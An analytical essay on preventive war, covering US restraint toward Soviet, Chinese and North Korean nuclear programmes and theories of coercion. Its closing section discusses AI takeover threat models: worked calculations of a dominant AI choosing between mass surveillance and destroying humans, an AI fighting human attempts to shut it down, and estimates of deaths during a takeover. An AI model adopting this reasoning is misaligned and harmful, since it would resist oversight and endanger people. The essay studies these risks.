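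Some officials thought he had greatly underestimated the loss. George Rathjens, of the government's arms control agency, argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States much more than China. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes a Pentagon forecast, based on assumed rapid growth in China's nuclear forces, that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. A loss that large would justify acting even if the probability of war were very low, but by the time of the forecast most of the government's analysts expected China to be cautious.

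After Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, the decision fell to Lyndon Johnson. On 15 September 1964, when a Chinese test seemed close, Bundy met Rusk, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the director of the CIA. They agreed that letting China test would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They would consider attacking the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action. Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States.

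President Johnson was also cautious because he was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace and was determined to keep China out of the Vietnam War. Rusk sent him a summary of Robert Johnson's studies, but nobody knows whether he read the full versions. Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the argument. American restraint towards the Chinese bomb therefore depended partly on what the Soviet government was willing to do and on who was president, since Kennedy might have decided differently.

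The government also had less drastic options. On 29 September it announced that China might soon test a bomb, to make the test less of a shock. After the test it promised to defend its Asian allies, restricted exports that might help the programme and kept watching it from aircraft and satellites.

### What American intelligence got wrong

American intelligence about China's nuclear programme was poor. Analysts believed that China would use plutonium from Baotou, and in August 1964 they predicted no test before the end of the year. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had produced its first uranium suitable for a bomb in January. Robert Johnson had been told that the plant was unfinished and might never work.

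An air attack on every known site would have hit Lanzhou, the source of the bomb, but a commando raid on Baotou alone would have missed it. Robert Johnson had thought a raid could destroy Baotou, and he considered a secret raid the politically easiest option, but he expected simultaneous attacks on several places to be hard to manage. The least risky attack could therefore have failed completely and still given China a reason to retaliate.

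### Judging restraint in hindsight

The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme looks good in hindsight. The Chinese bomb did not lead to the aggression Kennedy had feared, and within a decade President Nixon was seeking better relations with Beijing. The Soviet Union became much more worried about China than the United States was, and in 1969 it threatened China's nuclear programme during fighting on their border. Burr and Richelson judge that an American attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good.

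The fear of submarine attack also proved premature. In 1965 naval intelligence predicted that within a few years China would have a missile submarine that could strike American territory. Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and other officials proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

The decision to let the Soviet Union build its bomb is harder to judge. The absence of nuclear war since then could be partly luck. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent in every year since 1949, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent were equally likely should, after those 77 years, still give the higher figure a one in three chance. Survival so far is therefore fairly weak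 evidence that the danger was lower, and the danger has not ended.

The Pentagon study similarly argues that if nuclear weapons destroy more cities, the case for having forced the Baruch Plan on Stalin will seem much stronger. It adds that the Soviet bomb made it easier for China to get one, made the United States more willing to accept British and French bombs, and eventually helped others to defy the world's opposition. On this view, the best time to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was before a second country had them.

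A fair comparison also needs an estimate of what preventive war would have done, which nobody can observe. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls this kind of inquiry "writing the history that never happened". He warns that good historians embrace uncertainty, while policymakers want lessons.

What officials could have known at the time is better evidence than survival alone. In 1948 American planners expected a long war that would begin with the loss of Western Europe, and bombing alone would not have ended the Soviet programme. Even victory would not have preserved the American monopoly for long unless the United States was also prepared to stop every other country from building a bomb, including its ally Britain, which tested one in 1952. Robert Johnson's forecast is also better evidence than survival alone, because he gave reasons, before China had the bomb,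 for expecting it to be cautious, and it was. But he was forecasting the behaviour of one government, and a different government might have been less cautious.

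## Weak adversaries the United States fought or tolerated after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no state could match the United States or reliably protect a weaker country from it. Over the following decades, the United States fought several weak adversaries and left others alone. It did not attack North Korea, a poor and isolated country that built nuclear weapons, although the Clinton administration had a plan to attack it in 1994.

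### Weak states without a protector

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro argued that the only great power in the world will often have reasons to fight weak states. During the Cold War, a weak state that quarrelled with one superpower could often get help from the other. After 1991, a state that resisted the United States had to defend itself alone. It could not be sure that American aims would stay limited, so it had good reason to arm, preferably with nuclear weapons. The United States had equally good reason to stop it, because a government with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce or overthrow. The weak state might refuse to give in, even though it would probably lose a war, because giving in would certainly end its chance of becoming secure. The United States might then start a preventive war.

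A weak state could also seize something small and misjudge what the United States would accept. Iraq did this when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After the defeat, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." In 1999 Serbia hoped Russia would protect it from NATO's bombing over Kosovo, but Russia eventually pressed Serbia to accept NATO's terms.

The stronger side could lose very few soldiers in these wars. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro notes that Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army in 1991, yet American forces drove it out of Kuwait while losing only 148 troops in combat.

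The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance would bring peace, because no state could hope to win against the United States and weak ones would side with it. Monteiro accepts that dominance rules out war between great powers and that most weak states will go along with the strongest one, but his argument concerns the few that will not. He says his theory would no longer apply if the dominant state could control how every other state behaves abroad.

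### Thirteen years of war in twenty-two

By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. He compared this with earlier periods by counting "great power years", so that two great powers in one year count as two. Dividing his totals by calendar years instead gives the last row of this table:

| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
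|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per 100 great power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Such wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The United States fought much more often than the typical great power of the past. But a weak state has to worry about every great power, so the last row is more useful for judging the danger it faces. By that measure, the years after 1990 were more warlike than the Cold War but less warlike than the years before 1945, though some of the pre-1945 wars were between great powers.

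The count also depends heavily on the attacks of September 2001. Kuwait and Kosovo account for one year each, and Afghanistan and Iraq for the other 11. Without those two wars, the total would be 2 years in 22, or 9 per cent.

More importantly, the wars had different causes. The United States fought in 1991 to reverse Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, in 1999 over Serbian violence in Kosovo, and in 2001 because al-Qaeda had attacked it from Afghanistan. Only the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a preventive war. Monteiro's figures are therefore good evidence that a power without rivals often fights weak states, but they do little to show that it does so because those states might become dangerous. He says the period is too short to test his theory, but he expected the United States to use force against Iran's nuclear programme if necessary, 14 years before it did.

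### The plan to strike Yongbyon

American officials had begun worrying about North Korea's nuclear programme under the first President Bush. Dick Cheney, to whom Suskind later attributed the one percent doctrine, was then defence secretary. Declassified papers that Wampler (2017) published in *Engaging North Korea* show that Cheney told South Korean and Japanese leaders not to consider "military measures", because even discussing them could damage the diplomacy. A 1991 memorandum nevertheless called it "very likely" that North Korea would continue its weapons programme.

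North Korea was also in economic trouble. South Korea's national security adviser told the American ambassador that North Korean officers claimed to walk to work for their health, when they had no petrol. Without its nuclear programme, North Korea would have looked like a weakening enemy that the United States could safely leave alone.

In 1994 North Korea forced international inspectors out of its reactor complex at Yongbyon and unloaded fuel that contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the complex with stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. William Perry, the defence secretary, was sure the plan would work, but he set it aside without rejecting it. In Frontline's *William Perry*, a 2003 interview, he said the strike could have been "surgical", but that North Korea would quite likely have responded by starting a conventional war and perhaps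 invading the South.

Pentagon planners estimated that a second Korean war would cause up to a million military and civilian casualties, according to the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025). The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war* gives an estimate of 52,000 American military casualties in the first three months. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* summarises an article in which Perry and his assistant secretary, Ashton Carter, recalled preparing to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops.

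Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said that nobody expected the strike to end North Korea's programme. The hope was only that it would hurt the country enough to bring it back to the talks.

Under the threshold formula, the risk of retaliation can greatly raise the threshold for action. Suppose a North Korean bomb would eventually cause a loss of 100, and a strike would cause a loss of 1 and halve the danger. If North Korea could not retaliate, the threshold would be 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 per cent. If the strike also had a 30 per cent chance of starting a war that caused a loss of 100, its expected loss would be 31 and the threshold would be 62 per cent.

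Most of the people who would have died in such a war were Koreans, so North Korea's protection depended on how much American leaders cared about Korean lives. If American losses were a fifth of the total and the United States had counted only those, the threshold would have been just 14 per cent.

Clinton's government was still willing to run a serious risk of war. It planned to impose sanctions, although North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war and threatened to turn Seoul into a sea of flames. Perry wanted to send substantial reinforcements first, to reduce the casualties if North Korea attacked. He was explaining the options to Clinton on 16 June when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had told Carter he would stop work at Yongbyon in return for a different kind of reactor. Carter announced the offer on CNN, which made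 it very hard for Clinton to order a strike.

### How well Seoul's vulnerability protected North Korea

Gallucci said the intelligence agencies thought in 1994 that North Korea more likely than not already had one or two nuclear weapons. But the American commander in South Korea advised that the weapons would "add to the carnage" without changing the outcome of a war. The prospect of a large conventional war was enough to make Perry look for alternatives.

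People often explain this by pointing to the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul, but estimates of the damage vary widely. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* gave a conservative estimate of tens of thousands of casualties in the first hours of a war. The Dupuy Institute's *The CRS Casualty Estimates* (2017) quotes the same service's range of 30,000 to 300,000 deaths in the first days. The Nautilus Institute's *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality* estimates about 30,000 casualties, including wounded, if North Korea fired mainly into Seoul. If North Korea aimed at South Korean forces instead, the paper estimates about 3,000 casualties in the first few minutes, after which the rate would drop quickly as the defenders fired back.

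*Lost Seoul* (2025), by Nicholas Anderson and Daryl Press, found that South Korea's military modernisation and civil defence have greatly reduced the threat, according to a summary from the Elliott School, where Anderson teaches. But NBC Philadelphia's *Missiles aren't the only threat from North Korea* reports that the research organisation RAND, in a 2020 report, thought the guns would be difficult to destroy because North Korea shelters them underground.

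If Anderson and Press are right, North Korea's artillery should deter less than most people suppose. But their finding is weak evidence about 1994, when South Korea was probably less well prepared, and Perry was worried about a full-scale war, not just shelling. An exaggerated threat can also protect a weak state as long as its enemy believes it.

### From the Agreed Framework to the bomb

Later in 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would keep Yongbyon frozen under international inspection. The United States, South Korea and Japan would build North Korea two reactors less suited to making bombs, and provide fuel oil in the meantime. Once the new reactors reached a certain stage, North Korea would dismantle Yongbyon. Both sides would work towards a peace agreement and normal diplomatic relations.

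Many members of Congress hated the deal. Perry had to take the first $10 million to $15 million for oil from emergency defence funds. He told Frontline that Congress would never have accepted the peace agreement or diplomatic relations that the American negotiators had offered.

North Korea broke the spirit of the deal more seriously by secretly working on uranium enrichment. After it fired a missile over Japan in 1998, Clinton asked Perry and Ashton Carter to review American policy. They considered trying to bring down North Korea's government, but they saw little sign of dissent and thought the country could build a bomb before the pressure worked.

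*The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times in 2003, described their earlier advice on North Korea. They had wanted to tell the country that it did not need nuclear weapons, because its conventional forces already made war "a distinctly unpleasant prospect" for the United States. This was close to admitting that North Korea's deterrent worked. But they also proposed that the allies use every means of pressure, including some that risked war, if North Korea kept its weapons programmes. Its leaders could reasonably have concluded that their artillery might prevent an invasion but would not stop the pressure.

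Clinton came close to a wider agreement in 2000 but ran out of time, and George W. Bush put the policy under review. The United States stopped the oil deliveries because of the enrichment programme. In April 2003, two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that North Korea had nuclear weapons. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and by 2025 it had roughly 50 warheads.

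Monteiro thinks North Korea held back in the 1990s because openly building a bomb might have provoked a preventive war, then hurried to get one when American policy grew more aggressive after 2001. His account of the timing is plausible, but Perry and Carter write that American suspicions of secret nuclear work in the 1990s later proved correct, so Bush's policy probably sped up an existing effort rather than starting one.

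### Why threats by strong states often fail

North Korea was not unusual in defying a much stronger state. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened to use force if it refused. The targets complied in full in 41 per cent of cases, but less often when the threatening state was stronger:

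| State making the threat | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

These simple comparisons don't show that strength makes a threat less effective. Strong states may demand more. Most weak states may also give in to them without being threatened, so strong states end up threatening only the stubborn ones.

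Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argued that a weak state may resist a stronger one to protect its reputation. It may expect one concession to lead to more demands, so it tries to look too troublesome to push around, even if that means fighting a war it expects to lose.

Suppose a strong state demands something worth 10 from a weak state, which would lose 25 in a war. If the weak state gives in, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will face further demands worth 30, which fighting would prevent. It would therefore lose 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 on average by giving in, so it gives in. Now suppose the strong state becomes stronger. The weak state would lose 31 in a war, but the chance of further demands rises to 80 per cent because nobody else can restrain the strong state. The weak state would now lose 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 on average by giving in, so it fights, although it would lose more in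 a war than before.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), think the argument doesn't depend on reputation. A weak state may see nothing to gain by giving in because it expects the strong one to keep pressing it anyway. Tariq Aziz told UN inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not. A strong state therefore has to make believable both its threat to punish defiance and its promise to leave the weak state alone if it complies. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so.

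A survey experiment tested this argument by asking Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, people found its threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A record of restraint made the promises more believable. The results support the psychology behind the argument, but survey respondents had much less at stake than a government deciding whether to disarm.

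Libya's experience has probably made American promises not to overthrow a government harder to believe. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and he gave up his nuclear programme after 2003. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO overthrew and killed him.

### Does imbalance itself cause war?

Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, doubts that fear of further demands is enough to cause a war, because the strong state can ask for less today to make up for what it may demand tomorrow. In the example above, the weak state expects to lose 24 on average to later demands and would lose 31 in a war, so it would still accept a first demand of up to 7. If it expected to lose more than 31 to later demands, the strong state might have to give it something. The oil and reactors in the Agreed Framework look a little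 like such a concession.

Debs also criticises Sechser's model for assuming that the weaker state thinks another dispute is more likely than the stronger state does, and that this disagreement grows as their power becomes more unequal. The model doesn't explain why the two states would disagree in this way.

In Debs's own model, an imbalance of power can cause war because the strong state hopes to crush its opponent and never have to bargain with it again. Two states divide a prize in each of two periods, and the strong one does not know how well the weak one can fight. The strong state can make a generous offer that any opponent would accept, or a harsh one that only a feeble opponent would accept. If a tougher opponent refuses the harsh offer, the two states go to war, and a decisive victory gives the winner the whole prize in both periods.

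Suppose fighting a feeble opponent is decisive 90 per cent of the time, and the strong state wins 90 per cent of those fights. Fighting a tougher opponent is decisive half the time, and the strong state wins 60 per cent of those fights. Each side loses 5 per cent of one period's prize by fighting, and values the second period at 90 per cent of the first. If there were only one period, the strong state would make the harsh offer when the chance of facing a tougher opponent was below about 15 per cent. With two periods, the threshold rises to about 30 per cent, because the prospect of ending the problem for good makes the state willing to take twice as large a risk of war.

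This logic applies to a weak enemy that will never become stronger, a case the usual account of the commitment problem does not cover. It depends on the strong state being unsure how well its enemy can fight. If the strong state is unsure only how much its enemy is willing to suffer, an imbalance of power has no effect in the model. Debs compares the logic to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when most analysts expected Ukraine, the much weaker country, to collapse quickly.

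### Cuba, Venezuela and the reasons for restraint

After Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1962, President Kennedy promised not to invade the island. The United States kept up an economic embargo on its hostile neighbour but left the communist government in power for more than sixty years. It did not attack even after Cuba lost its Soviet protector in 1991, which suggests that losing a protector is not enough to bring on an attack.

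Monteiro explains that Cuba and Venezuela had to avoid any nuclear programme because starting one would have invited an American strike. This fits Cuba reasonably well, since it was too weak to threaten the United States and did not seek weapons that would have changed that. American leaders therefore had little to gain from a war, and their indifference probably protected Cuba more than its own forces did. The same is true of much of Africa, to which the United States paid little military attention after leaving Somalia in 1994.

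But the United States does not always leave weak states alone. In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, although the country had no nuclear weapons programme.

North Korea was different because the United States cared a great deal about its weapons and had a workable plan to attack them. Deterrence best explains why the United States held back. The nuclear ambitions of Iraq, Iran and Libya also worried the United States after 1991, and it eventually attacked all three, though it attacked Libya only after the country's nuclear programme had ended. None of them could threaten an American ally with a war as destructive as the one Perry feared in Korea.

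North Korea also bordered China. In the early 1990s American officials thought China was unlikely to do anything that might endanger the North Korean government. Because China had fought for North Korea in 1950, its proximity made an American attack more dangerous even without a promise to fight again. Some of the deterrence credited to the artillery facing Seoul may therefore have come from China.

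## Which causes of intolerance would apply to a dominant AI

The United States decided not to attack North Korea in 1994 because a war there might have caused a million casualties. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, expecting a short war that would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The table compares these decisions with the others, based mostly on what leaders believed at the time.

| Case and outcome | Likelihood of the threat | Harm the target could do in return | Cost of acting | Information | Expected to grow | Other motives |
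|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage, 149 BC: destroyed | Low for years | Little, Rome thought | Low expected, a three-year siege in fact | Good | Yes | Glory, greed, rule by intimidation |
| Soviet citizens, 1937–38: shot or imprisoned | Very low for each person | Almost none | Low for Stalin, high for the army and economy | Very poor | Only with a foreign ally | Police quotas, elections, Stalin's hold on power |
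| Al-Qaeda's search for a bomb, 2001: investigated | Very low | Terrorism, trouble from Pakistan | Low for detective work, high for force | Poor | Yes | Freedom to act without proof |
| Iraq, 2003: invaded | Thought high, in fact very low | Little, officials thought | $50–60 billion forecast, $1.8 trillion in fact | Poor but improving | Yes | Display of power, domestic politics |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026: bombed | Disputed | Limited in 2025, serious in 2026 | Low in 2025, high in 2026 | Good until June 2025, then poor | Yes, suddenly | Bringing down the government |
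| Soviet bomb, to 1949: tolerated | Bomb near certain, attack unlikely | Conquest of Western Europe | A world war | Poor | Yes | Moral objections and allies favoured restraint |
| Chinese bomb, 1964: tolerated | Bomb near certain, attack unlikely | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | Repeated strikes, political damage | Poor | Yes | An election favoured restraint |
| North Korea, 1994: tolerated after a deal | Bomb likely | Up to a million casualties | Low for the strike, very high for the war it might start | Partial | Yes, with a bomb | China's proximity favoured restraint |
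| Cuba, after 1991: tolerated | Very low | Little | Moderate, for little gain | Little needed | No | Kennedy's promise not to invade |

The harm a target could do in return best distinguishes the targets that strong states attacked from those they left alone. States mostly attacked when they expected little retaliation, and even the officials behind the one percent doctrine were careful with Pakistan and Russia. Expected growth in the threat doesn't distinguish the two groups, because leaders thought nearly all the targets would become more dangerous, including several they left alone. Poor information doesn't either, since American intelligence was poor on both Iraq and China, and the United States attacked only Iraq.

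China is the clearest exception. It could not have hit an American city in 1964, but the United States still did not attack, partly because a strike would have delayed China's nuclear program by only a few years. Cuba, another exception, could do little harm in return, but the United States left it alone, probably because the United States had little to gain from a war.

This sample is small and biased towards attacks. Wars produce records and books, but tolerating a weak neighbour often leaves no record because nobody explicitly decided to do it. Suppose strong states faced 1,000 weak enemies and attacked 20 of them. If historians wrote about 15 of the attacks and only 5 of the 980 tolerated enemies, three quarters of the cases they covered would be attacks, even though the states attacked only 2 per cent of their weak enemies. The cases also aren't independent, because one government made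 most of the decisions.

The same bias weakens a common argument about AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side. That may be true, but famous cases cannot establish how often it happens. They are more useful for identifying causes to look for in an AI.

### Cheap action and cheap surveillance

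A dominant AI would lose little by acting against people who could not hurt it in return, so a small threat would be enough to make it act. This cause applies to an AI more directly than any other in the table. But the same abilities would make people easier to watch, and the AI would have to compare watching them with acting against them.

Suppose that humans, if left alone, have a 10 per cent chance of causing the AI a loss of 100. Watching them costs 1 and removes 95 per cent of the danger. Destroying them costs 5, including anything the AI would miss about them, and removes all of it. The AI's total expected losses are:

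| | Watching | Destroying |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 1.5 | 5 |
| Both options cost a hundredth as much | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| The same, but watching also misses a hundredth as much | 0.015 | 0.05 |

If greater power only makes it easier to watch people or kill them, the AI does better to kill them, because the danger that remains under surveillance now outweighs the effort of killing them. The AI does better to watch if surveillance also becomes more reliable. The effect of greater power therefore depends on whether surveillance improves as fast as killing gets easier.

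Better surveillance could also remove the doubt that leads to mistaken attacks. In the example used for Iraq, peace became possible once the chance of catching a secret programme exceeded about 27 per cent. An AI that monitored data centres, chip factories and most messages would probably have a much higher chance than that.

Finding individual plotters is harder because they are rare, which is also why Stalin's police could not find spies. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are secretly working against the AI, and that it can check anyone with 99.9 per cent accuracy. One round of checks would flag nearly all the plotters, along with about 8 million innocent people. If the AI rechecks everyone it has flagged, and the errors are independent, about 8,000 innocent people would still be flagged after the second round and about 8 after the third. Stalin's police never made independent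 checks like these, because they used torture, which made a second check agree with the first.

After three rounds, the AI would have missed about 24 of the 8,000 plotters. An AI with a zero-tolerance policy could not accept that and would have to act against people who had failed only one check. Good information therefore protects innocent people only if the AI will tolerate a small risk.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions, which would reduce conflict from misperception. But they point out that AI systems learn partly from human data and may absorb its biases. Systems short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) might also miss things that people grasp intuitively.

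Goldstein is more pessimistic. He thinks failures of information are especially likely between humans and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. The first two reasons are mostly about what humans don't know about an AI. They could lead humans to attack an AI they had underestimated, but are less likely to make a dominant AI misjudge humans, whom it could study in great detail.

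Even perfect surveillance would show the AI only what people were doing and perhaps what they intended at the time, not what their grandchildren would want. Carthage and Iraq had this problem after they disarmed, because neither could prove that it would stay harmless. The AI might not need such proof if it could keep watching indefinitely, because it could act when somebody started to build something dangerous.

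### Ambition, factions and fear of a coup

Several of the motives in the table belong to people inside the attacking state. Roman commanders wanted glory, Soviet police chiefs wanted to please Stalin, and American politicians wanted to avoid blame for another attack. An AI with a single set of aims would face no elections or rivals for office, so Powell's account of a ruling faction that benefits from war would not apply to it.

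The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a more worrying conclusion from the same differences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he listed reasons why a human organisation with an overwhelming lead might not use it to take over the world. Its members might be content with less, follow rules of thumb, misunderstand their position, fail to coordinate, or decide that the drawbacks of a takeover outweighed the gains. He thought many of these restraints could be weaker in an AI.

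The best objection is that some of these weaknesses also cause attacks. Uncertainty about Iraq's weapons helped cause the invasion, and divided governments sometimes fight wars that united ones would avoid. An AI without these weaknesses would have fewer reasons to attack, but also fewer reasons to hold back. Bostrom was also asking whether an AI would seize power, while a dominant AI already has power and is choosing how to treat people who can no longer take it back.

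His argument is stronger if one adds moral repugnance at striking first, a restraint he did not emphasise in this list. The Pentagon study of the American nuclear monopoly gave it the most weight. An AI might not feel this repugnance, and American restraint would then be a poor guide to its behaviour. It is hard to know how poor, because the United States was also too weak in 1948 to win quickly.

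A dominant AI might still have factions, because it may be a group acting as one. Rendall and colleagues note that AIs able to copy themselves could far outnumber humans. Copies would start with the same aims, but some might develop different ones if they ran separately for years, learned different things and built improved versions of themselves. A breakaway copy would threaten the others far more than any human could, because it would start with the same abilities as them.

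An AI that feared a split among its copies would be in something like Stalin's position, and it might suspect humans even if they were helpless on their own. Stalin's government feared that resentful peasants would help a German invasion. The dominant copies might likewise fear that people would shelter a rebel copy or run machines for it. But an AI might be able to examine the inner workings of its copies, which no dictator can do with his officials. If that worked well, it would have much less reason to suspect anyone.

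### Fear of being shut down

An AI might attack humans because it expects them to attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game between humans, who can trust the AI or try to shut it down, and an AI, which can cooperate or fight. Humans do best if they trust the AI and it cooperates. If they shut down an AI that would have cooperated, they lose its benefits and it gets nothing. If they try to shut it down and it fights, both suffer heavy losses.

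The outcome depends on Δ, the AI's gain from fighting instead of cooperating. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be stable, because neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. If Δ is zero or positive, conflict is the only stable outcome, because humans expect betrayal and try to shut the AI down.

Rendall and colleagues add that each side might have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Governments could give an AI more reason to fear attack by fighting over it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. A system at the centre of such a bid could reasonably expect an attack.

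A dominant AI would no longer have this motive, because humans could not shut it down. The danger is therefore greatest during the struggle for power and just after it, when the AI is ahead but not secure. Redwood Research similarly concludes that a less powerful AI would probably kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to ensure success without killing them.

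### Humans as builders of a rival

The strongest argument that a dominant AI would still see humans as a threat is that they might build it a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first, but the second could be a real problem for it. Soares thinks that taking people apart for materials would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it owned from whatever they built next. Humans could promise not to build a rival, but later generations might break the promise.

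The best objection is that the AI has other options, such as controlling the chips, electricity and data centres that people need to build a superintelligence. That would deal with most of the danger. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so their production would be easy to find.

Controlling the chip factories might not be enough for ever. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. The AI might then also have to confiscate ordinary computers or watch everyone who used one. Robert Johnson saw a similar problem with China's nuclear programme in 1964 and concluded that a lasting solution would probably mean killing the scientists.

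The AI's choice depends on two very small numbers, the danger that remains after these precautions and the value it places on human survival. Suppose there is still a one in a billion chance that humans build a rival that takes everything from the AI. Killing everyone would be worthwhile if the AI values human survival at a trillionth of everything it will ever have, but not if it values it at a millionth. Nobody can estimate either number, so Soares's argument shows that an AI could have a reason to kill people, but not that this reason would outweigh its reasons to spare them.

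A reader commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* objects similarly to its other argument, that an AI would want the materials people are made of and the space they occupy. The reader guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and puts the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover at about 50 per cent, not 99.

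### How many people a takeover might kill

In notes for Redwood Research that he calls low-effort, Ryan Greenblatt also arrives at about 50 per cent, by different reasoning. He expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs (ones that go badly against their developers' intentions) take over, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent.

Fear of humans accounts for only part of this. He estimates that the largest cause of death would be industrial expansion, because AIs might build so much, so fast, that they boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. He thinks this would kill about 30 per cent of people on average, with a 15 per cent chance of extinction. A wish to kill or drastically alter people adds 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Violence during the takeover and killing afterwards to keep power add about 5.

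Greenblatt thinks people might survive the AIs' expansion because saving them would require so little. It would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. They could keep people alive in shelters even if they destroyed the rest of the biosphere. A very slight wish to keep humans alive could therefore be enough. That wish could come from the AIs' own preferences or from a deal with someone else who cared, such as aliens they might one day meet.

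He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least this slight wish. If they did, he gives a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough, perhaps because they were very impatient, were racing each other or never got round to it. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the wish exists and is enough. But he warns that it would do little to protect people whom an AI wanted to kill to secure its power, because sparing them could require it to give up much more.

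One reader objected that the chance of an AI caring even a little about people is only 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that getting an AI to care about actual people, and not some distorted substitute for them, requires so much success in alignment that the AI would probably not have taken over. Replacing the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation with 12 per cent lowers the chance that an AI's slight concern for people saves them from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

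The objection is serious, but it treats caring as close to all or nothing. Training could leave an AI with a weak preference for human survival and much stronger preferences for other things. There is little evidence for either figure. The history of preventive war cannot supply any, because it concerns fears like Rome's of Carthage, while an indifferent AI would cause these deaths as a by-product of construction.

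### Reasons for the strong to live with the weak

Goldstein observes that most conflicts don't end in war, because the sides would lose so much by fighting. States with opposed interests have lived alongside each other for centuries. But this peace depends partly on each side being able to hurt the other. A dominant AI could fight humans and lose almost nothing, so humans would need some other protection.

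Humans might be useful to a dominant AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that is misaligned, greedy and too strong for humans to punish. In the paper's model, humans avoid catastrophe if the AI is patient enough, even if they cannot escape it. Such an AI can keep taking a share of what people produce, so it gains when they do well. Economists call this an encompassing interest. The paper's bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity.

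The weak point in this argument is the assumption that human work stays valuable. Suppose people use some land and energy to produce goods worth 10 a year, and the AI takes 6. If its machines could produce 50 from the same land and energy, it would gain more by replacing the people, however patient it was. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes this point with an analogy from ecology. A predator needs its prey, so it loses out if it hunts the prey to extinction. AI is more like an invasive species that moves into an occupied niche, because developers design it to do the work that humans do.

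*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the relationship between humans and an AI as a bargain, in which the division of resources depends on what each side would have if they stopped cooperating. Suppose humans and an AI produce 100 together and split the gains from cooperation equally. If humans would have 10 on their own and the AI 60, cooperation adds 30, so humans end up with 25. If the AI would have 98 on its own and humans nothing, cooperation adds only 2, and humans end up with 1.

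Humans could live comfortably on even a small share. If total output had grown a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times what the whole economy produces now. But the bargain fails once the AI can do better without humans than with them. Humans would then depend on the AI's goodwill or on someone else's protection.

Other AIs might protect people from a dominant one. If each AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of caring about people, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten did. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same. In practice the chances would not be independent, because companies train AIs in similar ways. Competing AIs might also use up the Earth's resources faster to beat each other.

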